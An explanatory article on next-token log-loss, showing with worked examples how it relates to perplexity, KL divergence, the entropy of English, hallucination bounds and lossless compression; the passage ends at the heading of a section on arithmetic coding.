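# Next-token log-loss as distribution matching and compression

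## What next-token prediction and log-loss are

Next-token prediction is the task on which developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model goes through existing text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and at each point computes a probability for every piece of text, or token, that could come next. The training program then scores these probabilities using log-loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Training changes the model to lower this score. A lower score also means that the model's probabilities are closer to those of the text, as measured by KL divergence, and that the model can compress the text into a smaller file.

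In 1948 Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, described English as a sequence of symbols with probabilities, and soon afterwards he measured how well people guess the next letter. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use a version of the same score as a public measure of AI, both to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

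### From a text to a probability

A language model works on tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and adds the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a sample of text as a new token. It repeats this step until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones remain split into several.

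The model is a function that takes the sequence of tokens so far and outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each token. The softmax formula then takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every token gets a probability above zero. To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again.

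Predictions one token ahead also fix the probability of a whole text, by the chain rule of probability:

P(I, really, like, chocolate) = P(I) × P(really | I) × P(like | I really) × P(chocolate | I really like)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact because the probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and the same step repeats for any number of tokens. A model that predicts only the next token therefore still assigns a probability to every sentence or book, and that probability takes into account how the text's end relates to its beginning.

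### Log-loss in bits, in nats and as perplexity

The sentence comes from Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, who uses it to explain the score. Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives these probabilities, chosen here for easy arithmetic:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Minus log, in bits | Minus log, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | I | 1/8 | 3 | 2.08 |
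| I | really | 1/32 | 5 | 3.47 |
| I really | like | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 1/64 | 6 | 4.16 |
| Whole sentence | | 1/65,536 | 16 | 11.09 |
| Average per token | | | 4 | 2.77 |

Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. With base 2 the unit is the bit, and halving a token's probability adds exactly one bit to its loss. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Researchers also call log-loss cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

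Perplexity is the exponential of log-loss. Here the log-loss is 4 bits, or about 2.77 nats, so the perplexity is 16, whether calculated as 2 to the power 4 or *e* to the power 2.77. The model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

The score depends only on the probability the model gave the actual next token, so the loss on "chocolate" is 6 bits whether it was the model's top choice or its twentieth. Confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 1/1,024, the loss on that word would have been 10 bits, the average would have risen to 5 bits and the perplexity would have doubled to 32. By contrast, raising a token's probability from 1/2 to nearly 1 reduces the loss by at most one bit.

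### Training, held-out loss and the base model

In each training step, the program takes a run of consecutive tokens as input and uses the same run, shifted by one place, as the list of right answers, so nobody has to label anything. The network computes its probabilities for all positions in a single pass, and its design blocks each position from using the tokens after it, which include the answer. The program then computes the log-loss and works out, for each of the network's adjustable numbers (the weights), whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss. Finally, it moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process on more text.

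At the last stage of the network, the correction pushes up the logit of the real next token in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave it, which is 63/64 for "chocolate". It pushes down each other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. If the model already gave the real next token 99% probability, the correction is tiny. Wrong predictions never enter the input. Whatever the model predicted after "I really", its next input is "I really like", because that is what the text contains.

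A large network can also lower its loss on particular passages by memorizing them, so researchers report held-out loss, which is log-loss on text they kept out of training. The validation set in *Byte Language Models* (2026) holds 18,523 documents from sources including books, Wikipedia, Reddit and computer code. OpenAI used its own codebase as held-out text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the result as a series of losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out set. Held-out loss depends on the choice of text, since a model can be good at predicting code and mediocre at predicting novels.

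This training produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well write three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. One part is supervised fine-tuning, which applies next-token training to chosen examples of good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. Reinforcement learning optimizes reward, which a base model's log-loss does not measure.

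People disagree about how much each stage contributes. Raschka says pretraining (the usual name for the next-token stage) gives the model knowledge and post-training makes that knowledge accessible. Pachocki puts more weight on pretraining and sees the other methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence it creates. The blogger thezvi (2026) replied in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a score for pretraining alone leaves out at least half of what matters.

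### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Log-loss per token can't be compared directly between models that split text into tokens differently. Suppose a second tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and its model gives "choc" a probability of 1/32 and then "olate" a probability of 1/2. The product is 1/64, as before, and both models give the whole sentence the same probability, for a total log-loss of 16 bits. They predict this sentence equally well, but the second model's total is divided by five tokens instead of four. Its log-loss is therefore 3.2 bits per token instead of 4, and its perplexity is 9.2 instead of 16.

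The usual repair is to divide by something that belongs to the text. "I really like chocolate" takes up 23 bytes on a computer, one for each letter and space, whatever the tokenizer does. Both models therefore score 16/23, or about 0.70 bits per byte. When a source gives log-loss in nats per token, the conversion is

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × (log-loss in nats ÷ ln 2)

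where ln 2 is about 0.693.

The flaw could matter for OpenAI's series. thezvi notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed its tokenizer from cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, to o200k, which has about 200,000, and there is a concern that the published figures do not correct for the change. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens for the same text and more bits in each, so an uncorrected series would probably understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

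Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although many papers call it "tokenizer-agnostic". *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. Their loss on every token is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10 bits for 1,024 tokens and 17 bits for 131,072. A bigger vocabulary also means fewer tokens per byte, but the two effects do not cancel, so bits per byte still varies with vocabulary size. On English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The best size is 504 for Hindi text and about 117,000 for Russian.

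The head start comes from the tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding has already put frequent strings into single tokens, so even a uniform distribution over tokens favors ordinary text over gibberish. With a tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of equal length, and so learns nothing from data, every untrained model scores exactly 8 bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no score can have all three of the properties one would like: only the true probabilities do best, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models get the same score. Untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions, and a score with the first two properties has to distinguish between different predictions. Bits per byte lacks the third property, which seems the right one to give up when comparing how well models, together with their tokenizers, predict a given text.

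### Entropy, and Shannon's guessing experiment

Some log-loss is unavoidable. A fair coin lands heads half the time, the best possible prediction is 1/2 for each side, and every toss then costs 1 bit. Now take a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A predictor with the right probabilities pays 0.15 bits for each head and 3.32 bits for each tail, which averages

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits per toss.

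This minimum is the entropy of the coin. A predictor that assigns heads a probability of 50% has an expected log-loss of 1 bit per toss, and one that assigns heads too high a probability, 99%, has an expected log-loss of 0.68 bits. The general formula for entropy, for outcomes with probabilities p, is H = −Σ p log p. For text, the entropy is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the preceding ones, and no predictor can have a lower expected log-loss.

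The formula comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948). Shannon required that a measure of uncertainty change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and come out the same when one choice is broken into successive smaller ones. Only this formula meets all three requirements, up to the choice of unit. In the same paper, Shannon also did what amounts to next-token generation by hand. To imitate English, Shannon opened a book at random, noted a letter, opened the book elsewhere, read until that letter turned up, and wrote down the letter after it. The same method with words produced passages such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Longer contexts would have worked better, but Shannon judged the labor enormous.

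People can draw on those longer contexts when they predict text, so Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, trying again until each letter was right. The space counted as a 27th letter. In a typical run of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 right on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight. The main test used 100 fifteen-letter samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. In a similar test, the subject knew the 100 preceding letters, and the first guess was right 80 times in 100.

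Shannon's subject gave guesses instead of probabilities, so he had to estimate the entropy of English indirectly. If the subject had an identical twin who would guess in the same order, the twin could recover the whole text from the number of guesses each letter took (1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on). The numbers therefore carry as much information as the text. Since most of them are 1, their entropy is low, and their frequencies give an upper limit for the entropy of English. A separate argument gives a lower limit. With no preceding letters, the limits were 3.2 and 4.0 bits per letter. With 100 preceding letters, they were 0.6 and 1.3. Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English has an entropy of about one bit per letter, compared with 4.75 for evenly random letters.

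Shannon's experiment was small, and he said the sampling error was considerable. His lower limit also assumes an ideal guesser. Later methods still gave similar estimates, though mostly somewhat higher. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character from an experiment by Cover and King in which people placed bets, 1.46 from data compression, and 1.77 from a method based on matching strings.

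Scheibner and colleagues (2025) remark in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that language models are now essentially trained to play this game well. A model outputs its probabilities, so its log-loss can be calculated directly, without a twin. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token for one model, or 3.7 bits. At three to four characters per token, that is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's figure from 75 years earlier. The entropy may be lower, because a model's expected log-loss exceeds the entropy by the amount of error in the model's probabilities.

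## Proof that minimizing log-loss matches the data distribution

Suppose that training text comes from a data distribution p and that a model assigns probabilities q to the same texts. The model's expected log-loss then equals the entropy of p plus the KL divergence between p and q. Training cannot change the entropy, so any reduction in expected log-loss is an equal reduction in the divergence, and only a model with q = p reaches the minimum. Saying what p is for real text is harder than this proof, as is saying how much a small divergence at each token guarantees about a long document.

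### Entropy plus KL divergence

An outcome x, which can be a single token or a whole text, turns up with probability p(x) and then costs −log q(x). The expected log-loss is therefore

L(q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x) splits it into two parts:

L(q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log (p(x) ÷ q(x))

The first part is the entropy, which does not involve the model. The second part is the definition of KL divergence, so

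expected log-loss = entropy + KL(data‖model).

For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the predictor that gives heads 99% has a divergence of 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits, and the one that gives heads 50% has a divergence of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The divergence is never negative. This follows from one fact about natural logarithms: ln t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, and the two are equal only at t = 1. Put t = q(x) ÷ p(x) and sum over the outcomes that can occur, meaning those with p(x) above zero:

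−KL = Σ p(x) ln (q(x) ÷ p(x)) ≤ Σ p(x) (q(x) ÷ p(x) − 1) = Σ q(x) − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the model's probabilities for these outcomes add up to at most 1. The divergence is zero only if both inequalities are equalities. The left one is an equality only if q(x) = p(x) for every outcome that can occur. Those probabilities add up to 1, so q assigns zero probability to every other outcome. The data distribution is therefore the only optimum.

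Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives a better expected score than any other report. Some reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper. If the loss is one minus the probability given to the actual outcome, a predictor that gives heads probability h on the same coin has an expected loss of 0.9(1 − h) + 0.1h = 0.9 − 0.8h. This is lowest at h = 1, even though the coin lands tails one time in ten. Accuracy is not strictly proper either, since it is the same for a predictor that gives heads 51% as for one that gives heads 99%. With three or more outcomes, log-loss is the only smooth strictly proper score, apart from rescaling or adding a constant, that depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Squared error is also strictly proper, but it depends on how the model divided the remaining probability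 among the other outcomes.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Under both p and q, the chain rule turns the probability of a text into a product over its tokens. The logarithm of p ÷ q is then a sum over tokens, and averaging it over real texts gives

KL(whole text) = sum over positions of the average KL(next token in the data‖next token in the model)

The average at each position is over beginnings that come from real text, because p supplies them.

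For example, suppose the data contain "good morning" and "good evening" with probability 1/4 each and "thank you" with probability 1/2. A model starts with "good" with probability 3/4 and "thank" with probability 1/4. Its second-token probabilities match the data after "good", but it gives "you" a probability of only 1/4 after "thank". The divergence is 0.21 bits at the first token. At the second token, it is zero after "good" and 2 bits after "thank", which averages to 1 bit because half of the texts in the data start with "thank". The total is 1.21 bits. The model assigns the three whole texts probabilities of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/16, and computing the divergence directly from these and the data's 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 also gives 1.21 bits.

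A model that gets every next-token distribution right therefore gets the distribution of whole texts right, including stories and proofs whose writers planned the ending first. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) concludes that, statistically, predicting one token at a time is not a reason for models to state falsehoods. The paper adds that this ignores how much computation is needed. Writing a book usually takes many drafts, even though anyone can copy out the finished text word by word.

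The identity also doesn't show whether training finds the optimum. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task on which it does not. Several paths lead away from a central point, and one of them ends at a goal. The model is given the center, the goal and a list of all the connections, and has to write out the path from the center to the goal. During training the model sees the correct path so far, so it can find almost every next point by looking up the connection that leaves the previous one. Only the first step requires working out which path reaches the goal. Transformer and Mamba models learned the lookup but not the first step, and they failed on new graphs of the same type. With five paths, guessing the first step adds 2.3 bits of log-loss per answer and makes four in five answers wrong. Training the models to predict several tokens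 at once fixed the problem in some settings.

### The direction of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose that a passage has two common continuations and a rare one, with probabilities (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) in the data, and compare two imperfect models:

| Model | Probabilities | KL(data‖model), bits | KL(model‖data), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.46 | 0.98 |
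| Narrow | (0.97, 0.01, 0.02) | 2.27 | 0.90 |

Log-loss includes KL(data‖model), which weights each continuation by how often it occurs in the data. The narrow model gives very little probability to a continuation that occurs half the time, and has a log-loss of 6.6 bits whenever it occurs. The uniform model is far better by this measure. KL(model‖data) instead weights each continuation by the model's own probability, so the penalty is small for neglecting a common continuation and large for producing a rare one. The narrow model is slightly better by that measure.

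Log-loss thus favors broad coverage, which leads a model that cannot match the data exactly to produce implausible output. The uniform model produces the rare continuation a third of the time, compared with 2% in the data. If that continuation is a mistake, the uniform model has a much better log-loss than the narrow model but makes about 17 times as many mistakes.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a common form of post-training, averages over the model's own answers and usually subtracts a multiple of KL(model‖base model) from the reward. The trained model can therefore concentrate on a few high-reward answers, since dropping answers that make up half of the base model's probability adds only one bit to the KL divergence.

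### What the data distribution is

The identity concerns expected log-loss over the whole data distribution, but training can only lower the average loss on a finite sample. The same algebra applies to that sample, with its observed frequencies in place of p, so the model that minimizes training loss memorizes the sample. If the sample is 1,000 different texts, this model gives each of them probability 1/1,000 and every other text zero. Its training loss is about 10 bits per text, or 0.01 bits per token if the texts are 1,000 tokens long. Its loss on any new text is infinite. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model that repeats random training examples makes no errors if those examples have none, but fails to estimate the distribution.

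Fresh text from the same distribution gives an unbiased estimate of a fixed model's expected log-loss, so held-out loss, unlike training loss, equals entropy plus KL divergence, apart from sampling error. But a low training loss does not guarantee a low held-out loss. For a coin, counting outcomes can be enough to get close to the true distribution. If a coin has a 90% chance of heads and ten tosses give eight heads, the model that best fits the sample predicts heads with 80% probability, and its divergence from the true distribution is only 0.05 bits. Counting is not enough for text, because most passages longer than a few words occur only once. A model has to generalize from similar passages, and the identity between expected loss and entropy plus divergence does not determine how.

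The data distribution is an idealization. In *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note that in most applications the exact distribution is hard to obtain and the data are a single realization of it. For example, there is only one web, so we can't draw another to see how often a sentence would recur.

Developers also choose what the sample contains. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, describe training text as a combination of sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, news, books and scientific papers. Each source, and each fixed combination of sources, has its own distribution over statements. Suppose the words "The Moon landings were" occur equally often in a collection of articles and on a forum, and the next word is "faked" 1% of the time in the articles and 40% of the time on the forum. If the developer takes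 90% of the text from the articles and the rest from the forum, the optimal probability of "faked" is 4.9%. With equal shares, it is 20.5%. Both numbers measure how often "faked" comes next in the chosen mixture, which has no fixed relation to whether the claim is true. If the preceding text reveals its source, the optimal probability is close to that source's rate of 1% or 40%.

### Why the entropy of text is unknown

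A measured log-loss is the sum of entropy and divergence, and separating them requires knowing the source distribution p. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) observe in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that p is usually unknown, which is why people estimate it with a model.

Two models can be compared without knowing the entropy of the data. On the same text, the entropy cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, so a model with a log-loss of 1.9 nats per token is 0.1 nats closer to the data distribution than one with 2.0. But these numbers don't show whether the better model has closed half of the remaining gap or a hundredth of it. Log-loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy, and a lower bound needs another kind of argument, like Shannon's.

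Scaling laws offer an estimate by extrapolation. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the fit determines the other five numbers. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink toward zero and only E remains. Researchers call E the irreducible loss and often read it as an estimate of the entropy. Hoffmann and colleagues got 1.69 nats per token. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data from a published chart, fitted the formula again and got 1.82.

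For Chinchilla, DeepMind's model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.94 nats per token and the later fit predicts 1.97. Subtracting each fit's E leaves an estimated divergence from the data of 0.25 nats per token for the original fit and 0.16 for the later one. The predicted losses differ by 2%, but the later divergence estimate is more than a third lower.

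Each value of E also applies only to one tokenizer and one collection of text, and relies on the formula holding far beyond the models anyone trained. Even if it does, E is the limit for one family of networks and training methods. A better method might reach a lower loss, so E is at best an estimate of an upper bound on the entropy.

### Whether errors compound over long texts

A model learns from real text but writes by reading its own output. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta and New York University, argued that this dooms the whole approach. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

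P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which falls exponentially with length. LeCun's slide called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". With an error rate of 1% per token, the example that Bachmann and Nagarajan use, the probability of at least one error within 200 tokens is about 87%.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on strong assumptions. A slide from a New York University seminar, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the condition that errors are independent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists two more: the error rate is the same at every position, and no error can ever be repaired. Dropping only the last assumption changes the result substantially. Suppose a correct text goes wrong with probability 1% at each token, and a wrong one is corrected with probability 10%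 at each further token. After 200 tokens, the text is correct with probability 91%, compared with 13% under LeCun's formula, and the figure hardly falls after that. Miranda proposes testing which pattern fits real systems that can check their work and backtrack. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a program that does this could avoid the compounding if the underlying predictions are accurate.

#### What a small log-loss guarantees

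The KL identity leads to a bound that does not need LeCun's assumptions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, such as "the text contains a false step". By Pinsker's inequality,

total variation distance ≤ √(KL ÷ 2), with KL in nats.

Suppose a model's divergence is only 0.001 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens this adds up to 1 nat, and the bound is √0.5, about 0.71. So even a very good next-token predictor could write some type of 1,000-token text up to 71 percentage points more or less often than people do. The bound accounts for the model reading its own output, because it compares distributions over whole texts. For Chinchilla, at 0.16 nats per token, the bound passes 1, the largest possible distance, at the 13th token, so it is useless for texts of that length or longer.

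Divergence accumulates with length, but it includes harmless differences of style as well as errors, so these numbers do not show that the texts would be bad. Suppose that writers choose "big" and "large" equally often and that a model picks "large" 52% of the time. The divergence is 0.0008 nats per choice, which adds up to 1 nat over 1,250 choices. At that point a statistician could begin to tell the model's long texts from human ones, even though none of them contains a mistake.

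#### Results from imitation learning

Researchers in robotics face the same problem when a machine learns to drive from recordings of an expert and drifts into situations that the expert never met. Older analyses found that the damage could grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a better result for imitators trained with log-loss. If the expert's behavior is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ

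expert's reward − imitator's reward ≤ 8R × ln(2M ÷ δ) ÷ m

where R is the largest possible total reward, M is the number of different imitators that training could produce, and m is the number of complete demonstrations. The number of steps does not appear. The proof looks at the first departure from the expert's behavior. Until then the imitator is in situations that the expert also meets, so the probability of ever departing is the same whether one follows the expert's runs or the imitator's. Whatever goes wrong afterward can cost at most R.

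This result is compatible with LeCun's formula, because e, the error rate per token, need not stay fixed. Each demonstration of a longer task contains more steps to learn from. If the probability of an error anywhere in an answer of n tokens stays at about 10%, e has to fall roughly in inverse proportion to n. With e = 0.1 ÷ n, the probability of an answer without errors is (1 − 0.1 ÷ n)^n, which is close to 90% for any n.

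The guarantee requires that one of the possible imitators match the expert exactly and that all steps share the same weights, as they do in a language model. When the expert makes random choices, as happens in text, the guarantee improves more slowly with the number of demonstrations. It still does not depend on length if the total reward stays within a fixed range, but if each step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. The bound is also weak for large networks. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has so many possible settings that it would take more than 600 billion demonstrations to bring the bound below R.

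Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with imitators that had the same network design as the expert. Longer runs did not make imitation noticeably worse in a simulated walking task or the Atari game BeamRider, and made it only slightly worse in a car-racing task. But in the test closest to language, where the model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, the gap between expert and imitator grew with length. The researchers attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex expert, which they checked by measuring the size of the expert network's weights.

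#### When no available model fits the data

The main condition probably fails for real text, since no network of limited size is likely to match everything people write. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that in this case, even if some available model is close to the data, log-loss training can produce another whose squared distance from the data grows in proportion to the text's length until it reaches its maximum.

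For example, suppose that 90% of texts are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, 10% are 10,000 heads, and the available models are coins with a fixed bias. A fair coin would exactly match the distribution of the fair texts, but 55% of all tosses in the data are heads, so log-loss is lowest for a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. The difference is hard to see in ten tosses, but over 10,000 tosses this coin produces about 5,500 heads. The fair texts have about 5,000 and rarely differ from that by more than 100, so almost none of the model's output resembles a real text.

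Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that every training objective that sums per-token losses has this weakness to some degree. Other methods avoid it in principle, but they need an impractical amount of computation.

Some older evidence suggests that errors in real models have done more than simply accumulate. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compared the errors that two GPT-2 models made in estimating the probability of whole sentences with the average error per token multiplied by sentence length. The actual errors were larger, and the gap widened for longer sentences. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this is weak evidence about current models. Together, the results support LeCun's worry that small errors can add up, but not the claim that they must do so exponentially or that only a redesign would help.

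### What matching implies about truth

A model that matched its data exactly would repeat the data's false statements as often as they occur there. Kalai and Vempala proved that models can be expected to state falsehoods even if the training text contains none. Their theorem is about arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern would reveal, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that the training documents are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and contain at most one such fact each. It also assumes that false statements of this type greatly outnumber true ones, and that the model writes without a prompt. Finally, it assumes that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing.

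The argument starts from an estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 200,000 of a million facts in the training text appear exactly once, then the next fact drawn from the same distribution will be new with a probability of about 20%. A good predictor has to leave about that much probability for statements it has not seen. It cannot tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false, so it spends almost all of that 20% on falsehoods. In the simplest version of the theorem, with probability at least 99%,

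rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true ÷ false) − 7 ÷ √m

where m is the number of training documents and "true ÷ false" is the ratio of true to false statements of this type. With a million documents, a million false statements for every true one and perfect calibration, at least 19% of the model's statements are false.

A model is calibrated in this sense if, among the statements it produces with probability z, the average probability in the data is also z. The theorem does not apply to the memorizing model because that model is miscalibrated. It gives a fact seen once in a million documents a probability of one in a million, which is too high on average because the model assigns no probability to facts it has not seen.

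#### Why log-loss leads to calibration

Kalai and colleagues connect calibration to the training objective. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, q(T) the share of the model's output that falls in T, and p(T) the share of real text that does. Multiplying the model's probabilities in T by a number close to 1, then rescaling all its probabilities to sum to 1, changes the loss at the rate |q(T) − p(T)|. If the two shares differ, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so a network flexible enough to make it should end up with nearly equal shares. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, though calibration over answers A to D is easier to measure than calibration over statements.

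#### The extension to prompts and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues also extended the theorem to errors in general, to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". Their idea is that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, and use the model as a classifier that accepts a text if its probability is above 1 ÷ |E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Half of the test items are real texts, all of them valid, and half are errors picked at random. With T as the set of accepted texts, the classifier is wrong at the rate

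½ × (share of real text outside T) + ½ × (share of errors inside T).

Each error inside T has a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, so together these errors take up at least as much of the model's output as their share of E. Outside T, the model's total probability is at least the share of real text there, minus the calibration gap |q(T) − p(T)|. Valid texts can account for at most |V| ÷ |E| of that probability, and the rest goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives

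error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate as a classifier − |V| ÷ |E| − calibration gap

Birthdays are a typical case. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, nothing else in it helps to identify the date, and 364 of the possible dates are wrong. For such facts, the researchers assume that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that users ask each question with the same frequency as in the training data. If the data contain 100 million examples and 20% of them are the only example that answers their question, the bound implies that at least about 18% of a calibrated model's answers are wrong. The researchers also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the bound, so the bound cannot be made much stronger.

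Some systems can still avoid falsehoods. A program with a database of answers and a calculator can say "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong, though it would have a terrible log-loss as a model of text. The theorems therefore apply to well-calibrated base models, and post-training can give up some calibration to reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to make this trade because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The theorems also don't explain every false statement. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times in the training text, such as the titles of well-known articles, or about arithmetic, which follows rules.

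Das and Srivastava asked whether a model could avoid falsehoods by being miscalibrated. They define a model's innovation as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training text. If false statements greatly outnumber true ones and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model with any innovation almost certainly gives some probability to falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model still produces new statements. In this framework, a "fact" is any statement that the data distribution can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it writes something that Wikipedia's distribution would never contain, even if the statement is true. The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true excludes reasoning, since a model that can infer which new statements follow from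 its training text no longer has to treat them all as equally likely.

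## Proof that prediction and lossless compression are the same problem

A lossless compressor turns a text into a shorter string of bits from which a decoder can restore the original exactly. Any next-token predictor can be used as a lossless compressor. The compressed file is almost exactly as long as the predictor's total log-loss on the text, measured in bits. Any lossless compressor can also be used as a predictor. Both conversions work because a code of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−L.

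### Why a code of L bits amounts to a probability of 2^−L

A binary code gives each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder can always tell where each codeword ends. For the messages a, b and c, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, and the bits 10011 can only be decoded as "bac".

Short codewords are expensive. Once 0 stands for a, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all bit strings. The Kraft inequality makes this exact. If the codewords of a prefix code have lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, then

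2^−L₁ + 2^−L₂ + … ≤ 1

Roos, in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, proves the Kraft inequality with coin tosses. If you toss a fair coin repeatedly, write down 0 or 1 each time, and stop as soon as the bits spell a codeword of a prefix code, the probability of ending at a particular codeword of length L is 2^−L. The tosses can end at only one codeword, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies this inequality has a prefix code with those lengths. Choosing code lengths is therefore the same as choosing probabilities, with q = 2^−L and L = log₂(1/q), except that codewords must be a whole number of bits long.

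Shannon's source coding theorem, from the 1948 paper, states that no lossless code has an expected length below the entropy of the messages, and that some code comes within one bit of it. For the lower limit, take any prefix code and set q(x) = 2^−L(x). Then

expected length = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = entropy + Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) ÷ q(x))

The last sum has the form of a KL divergence, and it is never negative, because the proof for KL divergence needed only that the q's add up to at most 1, which the Kraft inequality guarantees. A code comes within one bit of the limit if each message's codeword has log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up. Rounding up makes each 2^−L at most p, so the lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality, and each is less than one bit above log₂(1/p). This solves the compression problem, provided that the encoder and the decoder both know the source distribution (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira,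 2026, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*).

One wasted bit is negligible for a whole book but significant for a single token. The coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, yet a codeword for one toss needs at least 1 bit. Coding the tosses in pairs, with lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits for the four possible pairs, lowers the average to 0.65 bits per toss. Longer blocks lower it further, but the list of codewords soon becomes too long to store, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^50 possible texts of ten tokens.

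### Arithmetic coding, step by step

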